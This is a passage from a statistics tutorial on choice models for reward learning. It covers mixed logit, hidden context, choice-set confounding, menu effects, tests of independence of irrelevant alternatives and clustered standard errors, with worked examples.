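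The mixed logit is a choice model for such a population. Each person follows the Luce rule with their own utilities, and the model averages over people. If type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the population and gives option $i$ a utility of $u_{k,i}$, then

$$P(i,M)=\sum_{k}\pi_k\,\frac{\exp(u_{k,i})}{\sum_{j\in M}\exp(u_{k,j})}$$

A researcher can also replace the types with a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve for how much people value a short answer, and estimate its average and spread. If the dataset records each person's type, the researcher doesn't need a mixture, because a Luce model that takes the type as an input fits both groups exactly.

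### Hidden context

Most reward models have no information about who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. The paper's main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's choices therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This badly hurts the students who need the grant, with little benefit to the majority.

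In the example of copied answers, every pair was equally common, so the Bradley–Terry model ranked options by their average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model also ranks options this way when there is hidden context, and they call the average the Borda count, after a voting rule. A separate classifier gives the same order, so it handles hidden context no better.

A Borda count measures how many people prefer an option and largely ignores how much they care. Suppose reading about the grant is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to everyone else. It is worth 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons. Regression on numerical ratings would recover the average if people could report their values accurately. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that pairwise choices from anonymous people are not enough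 to recover it. A 50/50 split could occur because everyone is indifferent, or because 32% of people prefer A by a utility difference of 4 and 68% prefer B by a difference of 1, which makes A better by 0.6 on average.

Annotators may also have a reason to misreport their preferences, because an answer's score depends on how it does against all the others. Someone who wants their favourite to win can vote against its closest rival even if they like that rival.

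Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. A wide distribution warns the developer that hidden context may matter. They tested this on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The model identified answers on which the two goals conflict, although its inputs did not include the annotators' instructions. Penalising answers with widely spread scores also made the model less likely to prefer the harmful answers that jailbreaks produce. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.)

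### What pairs hide and larger menus reveal

Different kinds of disagreement can also produce a 50/50 split. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) separate three explanations that look the same in anonymous forced-choice data.

| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Share who opt out if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies from moment to moment | 50% | 50% | 0% |
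| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking some people the same question twice identifies lasting disagreement, and an opt-out button identifies missing preferences. If a pick of A counts as +1 and a pick of B as −1, the variance between people's average answers is twice the gap between how often different people disagree and how often the same person gives two different answers (the first two columns). If those rates are 45% and 25%, the variance is 0.4. This calculation assumes that people answer afresh the second time, so it would overstate lasting disagreement if they remembered their first answer. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on simulated data that met their assumptions.

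Even a perfect measure of disagreement about each pair would not show which preferences are held by the same people, just as pairs could not show whether two buses were near-duplicates. In the example with two groups, every pair splits 50/50, as it would if everyone gave all three answers the same weight. The two populations' choices differ only when people pick from the full menu, where B gets 44% of picks with two groups and 33% with equal weights.

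Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use a simple identity to turn picks from three options into information about rankings:

$$P(i\text{ first},\,j\text{ second},\,k\text{ third})=P(j\text{ beats }k)-P(j\text{ best of three})$$

The identity holds because someone who prefers $j$ to $k$ must rank $i$ above or below $j$. With two groups, it gives 22% of people ranking A first and A′ second, and only 6% ranking A first and B second. If everyone gave the three answers equal weights, both figures would be 17%.

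Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, studied the same problem when annotators belong to unknown types. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) summarise the result in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*: pairwise choices cannot identify the distribution of preferences from finite data, so researchers need rankings of three or more answers. Recording who made each choice still helps. In the two-group population, a person who compares A with B and then A′ with B gives matching answers 82% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone is indifferent. But a few pairwise choices per person are generally consistent with many distributions of tastes.

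Modelling the correlations may not improve predictions much. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave several models a person's ranking of four options and had them predict the person's choice between two others. In simulated data where the options were equally popular but tastes were strongly correlated, the Luce rule was right 50% of the time, and a correlated model trained on choices among three options was right 79% of the time. On real ratings of jokes, films and sushi, the correlated model was never more than about two percentage points more accurate than the Luce rule. The researchers attribute this to some options being more popular with nearly everyone. A correlated model trained only on choices between two options did worse than the Luce rule on every real dataset, partly because it can learn correlations that don't exist.

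The correlations matter more when someone has to decide what to offer. In the sushi data, the Luce model's best menu of two was fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to the same people. The correlated model's best menu was tuna and sea urchin. Sea urchin divides opinion, but it appeals to people who don't like tuna, so more people found a favourite on that menu.

### When people see different menus

The mixed logit uses the same mixture of people for every menu. This is wrong if the menu depends on the person, as it does when a recommender system shows people what they already like. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) calls the resulting errors choice-set confounding.

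They illustrate it with people choosing a pet. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog 75% of the time. Nobody wants a fish. Three quarters of the cat people and a quarter of the dog people see a menu with just a cat and a dog. Everyone else sees a menu that also has a fish.

| Menu | Cat people among those who saw it | Share who picked the dog | Share if everyone had seen it |
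|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 10% | 70% | 62.5% |

Adding the fish to the menu seems to make dogs more attractive, although it changes nobody's preferences. Choice-set confounding occurs only when people differ and their menus depend on those differences. When both conditions hold, any pattern of choices is possible. For example, a different type of person could see each menu, with utilities that reproduce the choices made from it. A separate classifier has the same problem, since an option shown only to people who like it will have a high win rate.

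Confounding may explain some of the evidence against IIA in real data. Among San Francisco commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone. Among those who could also cycle, 83% drove alone. No mixed logit can reproduce this, because adding an option can't raise another option's probability for any type of person, so it can't raise the average either. But the analysts who prepared the data inferred each person's menu from the survey. For example, they included walking only if the destination was less than four miles away. People with different menus therefore also differed in circumstances, such as travel distance, that could affect their choices.

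Tomlinson and colleagues tested whether the menu itself affected choices by letting it change the utilities in their model. This improved the log-likelihood by 85 for trips to work and 96 for shopping trips, and both gains were highly significant. After they added the travellers' personal characteristics to the model, the gains fell to 20 and 29, and neither was significant. On hotel bookings from Expedia, the gain fell only from 2,345 to 2,294. Either the menu really affected those choices, or the recorded characteristics, such as the number of children in the party, were only weakly related to people's taste in hotels.

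One remedy is to add personal characteristics to the utilities, which works if those characteristics capture the relevant differences in taste. Another is to weight each record by $1/P(M\mid x)$, where $P(M\mid x)$ is the probability that a person with characteristics $x$ would see menu $M$. In the pet example, the records of cat people who saw the two-pet menu get a weight of 4/3, and those of dog people get 4. The weights restore the ratio of one cat person to three dog people, and the dog's share becomes the correct 62.5%.

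Weighting requires the information that determined people's menus, but not a complete description of their tastes. A company that runs its own recommender system may have that information, but a researcher who studies people browsing a shop probably won't. Every kind of person must also have some chance of seeing every menu. Combining the two remedies gives a correct result if either one's assumptions hold, though the estimates are less precise.

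In simulations, the more strongly a recommender favoured items people liked, the more accurate the models appeared on its data and the less accurate they appeared on random menus. Weighting improved their predictions for random menus, except when the model already included everything that determined people's tastes. On the Expedia data, weighting greatly reduced the apparent importance of price. A plausible reason is that Expedia had already selected hotels to suit each customer, who then picked the cheapest, whereas location and quality would matter more among random hotels. Tomlinson and colleagues had no bookings from random menus to check this.

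If the data don't include personal characteristics, the menu can be a clue to a person's tastes. Using data from an online shop, Tomlinson and colleagues grouped customers by the items they had viewed and fitted a Luce model to each group. These models fitted purchases better than a mixed logit with the same number of types, which inferred the types from the purchases alone. This method can predict what the same customers would choose from other menus, but not what new customers would choose.

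### When the menu changes what people want

An experimenter can rule out confounding by assigning menus at random. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated the attraction effect in experiments on products such as cars and beers. They found that adding an inferior option makes a similar but better option more popular. Suppose a menu has A, which explains how to blot and rinse a wine stain, and B, which suggests a dry cleaner. If we add a decoy that gives A's advice but leaves out a step, the decoy is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, so the attraction effect would raise A's share. In the red-bus problem, the effect is the opposite, because a similar option takes picks from A.

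No random-utility model can produce this effect. In these models, each option has a utility that doesn't depend on the menu, and the person picks the option with the highest utility. If A has the highest utility among A, B and the decoy, it also has a higher utility than B alone. Everyone who picks A from the larger menu would therefore pick it from the smaller one, so adding the decoy can't raise A's share. Economists call this property regularity. It holds whatever the distribution of the errors, so it applies to the Luce rule, the nested logit, the mixed logit and models with correlated errors. At best, a nested logit can keep the decoy from lowering A's share.

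In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the effect appeared when numbers described the products, but mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products themselves. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that the decoy is worse and don't already have a strong preference. Chatbot answers are long, and a reader may easily miss that one is a worse version of another, so the effect may not be large there.

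The compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, is a tendency to choose the middle option. Suppose customers split evenly between an £8 bottle of wine and a £15 one. After a shop adds a £30 bottle, 25% choose the cheapest, 50% the middle one and 25% the most expensive. The odds of choosing the middle bottle over the cheapest have doubled, which violates IIA. Neither original bottle's share has risen, so a random-utility model can still reproduce these numbers, but only if everyone who picks the £30 bottle would otherwise have bought the £8 one. More plausibly, the £30 bottle made £15 seem moderate.

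### Scoring each option in light of its menu

To represent these effects, a model can let an option's utility depend on the rest of the menu. In the context-dependent utility model (CDM), each of the other options raises or lowers it:

$$u_i(M)=\sum_{j\in M,\;j\ne i}p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the effect of option $j$ on the utility of option $i$. Suppose A and B do not affect each other and each gets half the picks. Adding a decoy with a utility of −3 raises A's utility by 1 and leaves B's unchanged. A's share then rises to 72%, B's falls to 27% and the decoy gets 1%.

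The linear context logit (LCL) does something similar with features, so it can score new options. It lets each feature's weight depend on the average features of the options on the menu. For example, price might matter less when all the hotels on the menu are expensive.

| Model | Number of parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Luce rule, one utility per option | $n$ | 10 options: 10 |
| CDM | $n(n-1)$ | 10 options: 90 |
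| Separate probabilities for every menu | $(n-2)2^{n-1}+1$ | 10 options: 4,097 |
| Luce rule, weighted features | $d$ | 5 features: 5 |
| LCL | $d(d+1)$ | 5 features: 30 |

The extra parameters require more data, and the data must include the right combinations of options. If the decoy never appears in a menu with A, the researcher can't estimate its effect on A. With 1,000 options, a CDM has 999,000 parameters, and many pairs of options may never appear in the same menu.

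A more serious problem is that these models can't distinguish a menu that changed people's preferences from one that merely reflected them. Tomlinson and colleagues start with a Luce model, use the menu as a proxy for missing information about the person, and derive essentially the same formula as the CDM. In the pet example, a CDM would learn that fish make dogs more attractive. This would improve its predictions as long as the same kinds of people kept seeing the same menus, but it would mislead a shop that wanted to sell more dogs by stocking fish.

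### When people overlook a difference

On a menu of two, the CDM has a separate effect for each pair of options, so it can fit any set of pairwise probabilities. A Bradley–Terry model can't, since its log-odds have to add up along a chain. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows how limited attention can violate this condition even when everyone would agree on the same ranking after careful thought. In this model, the log-odds that a person picks $i$ over $j$ are

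$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}(R_i-R_j)$$

An option's considered value, $R$, is the value the person would give it after taking in all the relevant information. The multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ represents how much attention the person gives the comparison, and $\eta_{ij}$ represents habits such as favouring the answer on the left.

People may split their votes evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because they overlook an important difference. If one answer about the wine stain recommends a product that slowly damages wool, readers who don't know this may think the answers are equally good. A Bradley–Terry model would give the two answers the same utility in either case.

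If attention is the same for every comparison and there are no habits, the log-odds are the differences in considered value times a constant, and the model ranks the options correctly. Uneven attention can reverse the model's ranking. In Xing's example, A, B and C have considered values of 2, 1 and 0. People easily notice the difference between B and C but pay much less attention to the other differences. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, so people choose the better option more often in every pair. The table shows the results if each pair is equally common.

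| Option | Considered value | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry utility | Classifier utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60% | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 64% | 1.11 | 0.58 |
| C | 0 | 26% | 0 | −1.04 |

The Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A, although 60% of people prefer A when they compare the two directly. This happens because B beats C easily, which raises B's average win rate. A separate classifier also ranks options by their win rates in this example, so it makes the same mistake. The result depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If people compared A with B 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, both methods would rank A first.

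Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training makes a Bradley–Terry model's probabilities as close as possible to the true ones on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. The mix of comparisons therefore affects the result only when the model can't match every true probability, and the mix then determines which pairs the model fits badly.

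Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case in which a Bradley–Terry model always fits. Suppose that for each prompt, the winning and losing answers are drawn independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$, as when a developer pairs a good chatbot's answer with a bad chatbot's and labels the good chatbot's answer the winner. The Bradley–Terry utility of an answer $y$ is then $\log[p_+(y)/p_-(y)]$. A separate classifier trained to tell winners from losers estimates the same quantity, so the two methods agree on the utilities as well as the ranking of answers. But these utilities measure how typical an answer is of the good chatbot, which may differ from how much people like it.

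### Testing whether any single score fits

The log-odds in Xing's example fail a simple test. Follow a cycle of comparisons from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and add up the log-odds:

$$\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}=0.4+2-0.4=2$$

If each option had a single utility, every utility would appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total would be zero. Xing proves that, when chains of comparisons link all the options, a single set of utilities exactly fits the comparisons if and only if the total is zero around every cycle. The total can be nonzero even if the majority preferences are consistent, as they are here.

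Real vote counts contain sampling noise, so the totals are never exactly zero. Xing applied the test to 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, after removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes. Even the best-fitting utilities left 4.2% of the squared variation in the log-odds unexplained. In simulations where a Bradley–Terry model was true, noise alone left an average of 2.5% unexplained, and 4.2% or more in only 0.8% of runs. The violation is therefore probably real but small. After allowing for noise, using one score per chatbot loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the 1 bit in a fair coin toss.

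The test does not show that inattention is the cause. Xing found the largest estimated excess for coding questions, which would fit inattention because their answers take more effort to judge. But pooling votes across many people and prompts can also create cycles, and the more decisive votes between related chatbots would have the same effect.

In the example of copied answers, pooling three groups created a cycle. A simpler cycle arises when three equal groups rank three answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, and the log-odds around the cycle sum to $3\log 2$, or 2.08. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more detailed description of the answers can expose a reward model to more of these conflicts. A crude description may treat A and C as the same answer, so the model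 misses the difference between them but has no cycle to fit. A fuller description lets the model distinguish A from C, but the data then contain a cycle that it cannot fit exactly. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

A model that reads both answers together can represent a cycle, but it has no single score to maximise. Raheja and Pochhi describe an alternative, Nash learning, which looks for a chatbot whose answers win at least half the time against any other chatbot's. In the three-group example, that chatbot would give each of the three answers a third of the time.

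This approach deals with inconsistent preferences, but it can't recover a difference that people failed to notice. Xing proves that pairwise choices alone can't separate considered value from attention and habit, however many choices there are. Even if a researcher knew how attentive people were, low attention would make their choices much less informative. Suppose the difference in value between two answers, weighted by attention, $\beta_{ij}(R_i-R_j)$, is either 1 or −1, and the researcher wants to identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's bound, this takes at least 4 choices, or at least 325 if people are a tenth as attentive.

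## Checking a fitted model

Near-copies, differences in taste and overlooked details all cause prediction errors, and a researcher can often find these problems by comparing a fitted model's predictions with choices that weren't used to fit it. Accuracy, the share of labels predicted correctly, is the usual score for a classifier, but it doesn't help here. When a person picks one of ten options, nine of the ten labels are "not picked", so a classifier that always predicts "not picked" is 90% accurate but never identifies the chosen option.

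### Scoring whole menus

The hit rate, the share of menus in which the person picked the top-scored option, avoids this problem. So does the log loss per menu, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the picked option, averaged over menus. On menus of ten, guessing at random has a hit rate of 10% and a log loss of $\log 10$, or 2.30. To compute the log loss of a separate classifier, the researcher first has to rescale its outputs to sum to one on each menu. Otherwise, a classifier could get a perfect score by giving every option a probability of 1.

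The hit rate depends only on the order of the estimated utilities, while the log loss also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose the true utilities of three answers are 1, 0 and −1, and a model estimates them as 2, 0 and −2. Its hit rate is 66.5%, the same as for the true utilities, but its log loss is 0.99 instead of 0.83. Giving each answer equal probability would result in a log loss of 1.10. A researcher can measure the error in the gaps by finding the multiplier for all the estimated utilities that minimises the log loss on new menus, which is 0.5 in this example. A multiplier below 1 means that the model's gaps are too large, and one above 1 means that they are too small.

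A hit rate of 50% is no better than chance on pairs but very good on menus of ten. If menus vary in size, the chance baseline has to vary too. Utting and colleagues calculated a separate chance level for each menu when they tested whether speakers favoured the most predictable ending.

### What to hold out

Researchers score a model on data they kept out of training, and their choice of what to keep out determines which failures they can find.

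Holding out whole menus exposes overfitting. Splitting individual rows at random does not work, because it can put rows from one menu in both the training and test sets. If a menu offers A, B and C, and the training data contain the "not picked" rows for B and C, then A must have been picked, and a model with an intercept for each menu can use this. Pairs from one ranking cause the same problem, since A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C. For a reward model, holding out all the menus for a given prompt is safer, because the same answers may appear on several of them.

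Held-out menus usually resemble the training menus, so a model can do well on them and still fail on new combinations of options. In the earlier example with a strong option S and a weak option W, the training data never compared A with B directly, so only test data that compared them would reveal the rescaled classifier's mistake about which one people prefer. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) used held-out pairs to check a Bradley–Terry model of language models' choices between films. It also counted how often three films formed a cycle and, to allow for noise, compared that count with the count in choices simulated from the fitted model on the same pairs.

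Testing a preference model on people whose choices were not used to train it shows whether it works for new people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason and one from a model without that training. The readers chose the reasoning model's story 55% of the time on average, but individual readers ranged from 37% to 80%. A preference model trained and tested on the same seven readers could score well by learning their individual tastes but still predict an eighth reader's choices poorly.

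Training a model on pairs and testing it on triples exposes failures of IIA. In the red-bus example, the Luce rule fits the pairs perfectly, but its log loss on triples is 1.10, against 1.04 for the correct probabilities. The gap is small, but about 140 choices from triples are enough to make it twice its standard error. The pairs and triples must be assigned to people at random to rule out choice-set confounding.

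### Calibration

A model is calibrated if people pick 30% of the options to which it gives a 30% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, a researcher groups options with similar predicted probabilities and compares the average prediction in each group with the share that people picked. For a group of 100 options with a 30% chance, the observed share has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a share of 35% would not be evidence of a problem.

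Separate classifiers tend to pass this check before rescaling, because they estimate win rates. Even when they pass, their predictions for particular menus can be badly wrong. The table continues the example with S and W, where A is compared with S, S with W, and W with B equally often. It gives the chance that the first option in each comparison wins.

| Comparison | Actual | Classifier output | Output divided by menu total | Softmax of classifier utilities |
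|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against S | 20.0% | 20.0% | 18.7% | 3.6% |
| W against S | 5.9% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 3.5% |
| W against B | 33.3% | 19.6% | 22.7% | 10.9% |
| Average | 19.7% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 6.0% |

If the researcher groups all three rows as "about 20%", the raw outputs look perfectly calibrated, and the outputs divided by the menu total look almost perfectly calibrated. Yet both put W's probability of beating S at three times its true value. Splitting the group by the strength of the rival reveals the error. Putting the classifier's utilities through a softmax gives much worse results, and an ordinary calibration check would show this. A choice model would reproduce the actual figures in every row, because the choices in this example follow the Luce rule.

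### The Hausman–McFadden test

If IIA holds, removing an option from the menu should not change the estimated weights, apart from noise. *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1981) turned this into a statistical test that became the most widely used check of IIA.

Suppose 1,000 people choose among three new answers, A, B and C, and only A cites a source. The model has a single weight, $\beta$, for citing a source, so A has a utility of $\beta$ and B and C each have 0. 500 people pick A, 220 pick B and 280 pick C.

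1. Fit the model to everyone. B and C average 250 picks, so the estimate of $\beta$ is $\log(500/250)=0.693$. Its variance is $1/500+1/500=0.00400$.
2. Remove C from the menu, drop the 280 people who picked it, and fit the model again. The estimate is now $\log(500/220)=0.821$, with a variance of $1/500+1/220=0.00655$.
3. Subtract. The estimates differ by 0.128, and the variance of this difference is $0.00655-0.00400=0.00255$. The variances subtract because, if the model is correct, the first fit makes the best possible use of the data.
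4. Divide the squared difference by its variance, which gives 6.4. If the model were correct, this number would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of samples, so the test rejects the model.

With several weights, the same calculation uses vectors and matrices. If $\hat\theta_f$ and $\hat\theta_r$ are the estimates from the full and reduced menus, and $V_f$ and $V_r$ are their estimated covariance matrices, the test statistic is

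$$T=(\hat\theta_r-\hat\theta_f)^\top\,(V_r-V_f)^{-1}\,(\hat\theta_r-\hat\theta_f)$$

The researcher compares $T$ with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as there are weights in the reduced model.

A rejection can mean that IIA is false or that the model left something out of the utilities. In the example, A and B may be near-copies, so that most people who pick A would otherwise pick B. A nested logit with A and B in one nest and $\lambda=0.80$ fits the counts exactly. But B may instead be worse than C in some way that the model left out. A Luce model that sets B's utility 0.24 below C's also fits exactly, and it satisfies IIA. Choices from this one menu can't distinguish the two explanations. Offering people only B and C would help, since the nested logit predicts an even split and the Luce model predicts 44% for B.

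Hausman and McFadden give the same warning about their own study of 1,408 American households, which had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. When they removed the "no dryer" option, the weight on operating cost almost tripled, and the implied rate at which households discounted future savings fell from about 120% a year to about 40%. The test statistic was 20.9, above the 1% threshold of 16.8, so they rejected the Luce rule. They rejected it again when they tested it against a nested logit that grouped the two kinds of dryer. But the rejection was even stronger against a nested logit that grouped gas dryers with having no dryer, which makes little sense, so the test can reject the Luce rule in favour of the wrong grouping.

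### False alarms and negative results

For a three-option example with one weight, like the one above, Hausman and McFadden calculated that a test at the 5% level would wrongly reject a true Luce model 5.0% of the time with 1,000 choices. The tests did worse in later simulations with more weights. *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Fry and Harris, 1993) found that tests that divide up the menu are unreliable in small samples. *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models* (Fok and Paap, 2019) simulated choices that followed the Luce rule exactly, with four options to choose from. The Hausman–McFadden test at the 5% level rejected the rule 15% of the time with 1,000 choices and 8% of the time with 10,000. Results also depend on which option the researcher removes, and trying several removals increases the chance of a false rejection.

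The test statistic can even be negative, although a squared difference divided by a variance should never be. Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, found that 16.2% of the values reported in published studies were negative. Most of those studies treated a negative value as support for IIA, as Hausman and McFadden had suggested. Vijverberg traces the problem to $V_r$, which software usually calculates using only the people who picked one of the remaining options. This ignores that a different sample of choices would have left a different group of people, so $V_r-V_f$ may not be a valid covariance matrix. The corrected calculation uses everyone, weighted by their predicted chance of picking a remaining option.

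The correction brings false alarms close to the intended rate, but the test still misses many violations. In two of Vijverberg's three simulated settings, with 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.75 between the errors of similar options, the test detected the violation at most 30% of the time.

Fok and Paap propose a test that checks whether one set of weights fits every pair of options, without removing any option. It compares each pair using only the people who chose one of the two, as Begg and Gray's method does for pairs that include the baseline. In simulations with 400 choices, it detected a nested logit 64% of the time, compared with 10% for the Hausman–McFadden test after adjusting for false alarms. It was much less sensitive to differences in taste, detecting a mixed logit 8% of the time with 400 choices and 66% with 10,000. With a few hundred choices, finding no violation is therefore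 only weak evidence that people have the same tastes.

### How much data a test of IIA needs

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, ask how many choices any test would need to detect every possible violation of a given size. With $n$ options, the number is at least proportional to

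$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\;2^{n/2}}{(\log n)^{5/2}\,\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the choice probabilities are from the nearest set that satisfies IIA. Going from 20 options to 40 multiplies this by about 860. The number grows so fast because $n$ options can form about $2^n$ menus, and people could violate IIA on any of them in a different way.

If the researcher cares only about violations that show up in pairs, the lower limit on the number of choices needed is proportional to $n/\delta^2$, so doubling the number of options only doubles it. These are lower limits, so even the best test may need more choices. For pairs, *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) provides a test and proves that, apart from a constant factor, no other test can reliably detect smaller violations. But a test on pairs can't show the effect of adding a third option.

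A researcher who suspects a particular group of options can test much more effectively, because there is only one violation to look for. To test whether the two buses are near-copies, the researcher can offer some people the car and the red bus, offer others all three options, and compare the odds of choosing the car over the red bus. Perfect copies shift the log-odds by 0.69, and about 160 people per menu would give an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the 5% level. This sample size doesn't depend on how many other options the dataset contains. Detecting a shift of 0.10, the average that Bakshi and colleagues found for answers from related chatbots, would take over 9,000 judgments per menu.

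When the data contain only pairwise choices, the researcher can compare the direct odds between two similar options with the odds implied by their results against other options, as Bakshi and colleagues did for Chatbot Arena. In either case, the researcher should name the group before looking at the choices, because searching the data for the most suspicious group and then testing it on the same data would produce many false alarms.

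### Standard errors by menu or person

All these checks need a standard error, and the usual formula assumes that every result is independent. The results are often related, either because they come from one menu or because one person made many choices. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a clustered standard error for the average of $n$ scores, such as log losses:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

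Here $SE$ is the usual standard error, $\bar s$ is the overall average, and $s_{i,c}$ is score $i$ in cluster $c$. The added term is positive when scores in the same cluster tend to be high or low together. If the scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. To calculate the variance of a fitted model's weights, the researcher adds up the gradients within each cluster and uses these totals.

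Even a weak correlation between results from the same person matters when each person makes many choices. Suppose 50 people each choose from 40 menus, and the model's hit rate is 50%. Treating the 2,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the correct standard error is 2.5 points, and the 2,000 choices carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study in which 65 people chose between infographics, says that its standard errors are only approximate and that the standard correction is to cluster by person.

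Sometimes judgments are correlated both within menus and within people. In the study of short stories, readers preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's in 60% of 140 judgments. If those judgments were independent, the 95% interval would be 52% to 68%, which would suggest a real preference for GPT-5. The researchers used a model that allowed for differences between readers and between story pairs, and got an interval of 43% to 78%, which includes 50%. Clustering by story pair alone would not have been enough, because readers varied more than story pairs in 12 of the 18 models they fitted. Clustering by reader would also have been unreliable, because the clustered formula tends to understate uncertainty with as few as seven clusters.

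A model like this one, which gives each cluster its own random intercept, assumes that any two results in a cluster are equally related, and to the same degree in every cluster. The clustered formula doesn't assume this, so *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing the two methods to check the assumption. Neither method handles options that appear on several menus. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) analysed pairs of jokes, and the same joke could appear in many pairs, so it used a formula that treats any two pairs that share a joke as related.

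Rankings split into pairs need clustering too, because the pairs from one ranking are not independent. If a ranking has $K$ equally attractive answers, the correct standard error is $\sqrt{(K+1)/3}$ times the one that assumes independent pairs. Assuming independence therefore raises a test's false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to 9% with three answers, 13% with four and 28% with nine. Suppose a researcher splits rankings of nine such answers into pairs and estimates that citing a source adds 0.05 to an answer's utility, with a reported standard error of 0.02. The estimate looks significant, at 2.5 standard errors from zero, but the correct standard error is 0.037, which puts it only 1.4 standard errors away.

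### Symptoms and likely causes

The table lists patterns that these checks can reveal, with a likely cause and a way to confirm it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| An option's score falls when it faces stronger rivals, though its results against its old rivals haven't changed | The model is estimating win rates | Test on pairs of options that never met in training |
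| High hit rate but poor log loss | The gaps between utilities are too large or too small | Fit one multiplier to all the utilities on held-out menus |
| Accurate on pairs, but overestimates similar options on larger menus | Near-copies | Replace one similar option with an unrelated one of equal strength |
| Accurate for known people, poor for new ones | Tastes differ, and the training data cover too few people | Hold out more people and compare errors between them |
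| The odds between two options change with the menu, but only where the menus weren't random | Different people saw different menus | Assign menus at random, or weight by each person's chance of seeing the menu |
| A clear effect disappears after clustering | A few people or menus supplied most of the evidence | Leave out one person or menu at a time |

Prediction errors concentrated among similar options are the hardest to interpret, because either a missing feature or shared errors can cause them. If a reward model underrates two answers that both explain how to test a stain remover on a hidden seam, it may have failed to learn that people value this advice. Replacing one of the two with an unrelated answer helps to separate the causes. The model would still underrate the remaining answer if a feature were missing, but not if the near-copy had caused the problem.
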